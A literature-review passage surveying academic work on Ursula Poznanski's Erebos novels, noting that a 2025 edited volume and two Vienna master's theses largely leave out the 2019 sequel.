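Scholarship on Poznanski is mostly about her other books. Lison and Standke's 2025 edited volume contains five chapters on *Erebos*, none of which mentions the sequel in its title. Olaf Kutzmutz, who taught Poznanski's writing seminars, examines how she built the novel. Johannes Krause writes about its virtual world, and Thomas Küpper about computer games and ideas of what is normal. The other two chapters are about teaching. Johannes Thiele explores how classes could use AI to work on the book with text, images and music, and Yvonne Hörmann proposes a method for helping pupils understand it.

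The sequel may still appear in the volume. Rebecca Moltmann writes about the worlds in Poznanski's books for young people and Diana Schmidt about split identities in virtual worlds, and Nick's return as Sarius would suit either subject. But the collection is largely for teachers, so it probably favours the first novel, which won a prize and which a class can read on its own.

Two master's theses from the University of Vienna also do not cover the sequel. Meinitzer (2021), in *Im Untergrund*, studies cellars, tunnels and underground railways in six of Poznanski's thrillers and asks whether what happens there makes the young characters more independent and confident. The first *Erebos* is among the six, but Meinitzer leaves out everything published after 2018 to save space, which excludes the 2019 sequel.

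*Vaterbilder im Adoleszenzroman anhand ausgewählter Jugendthriller Ursula Poznanskis* (Hödl, 2023) has no such cut-off, but it covers neither of the two *Erebos* novels then available. Hödl sorts fathers into mocking, manipulative, absent and encouraging ones. She chose *Saeculum*, *Layers*, *Aquila* and the Eleria trilogy because the main characters' relationships with their parents are central to them. By that criterion, leaving out the *Erebos* novels is reasonable, since Nick's parents matter little to the plot, although other parents and their children matter a great deal in both books.
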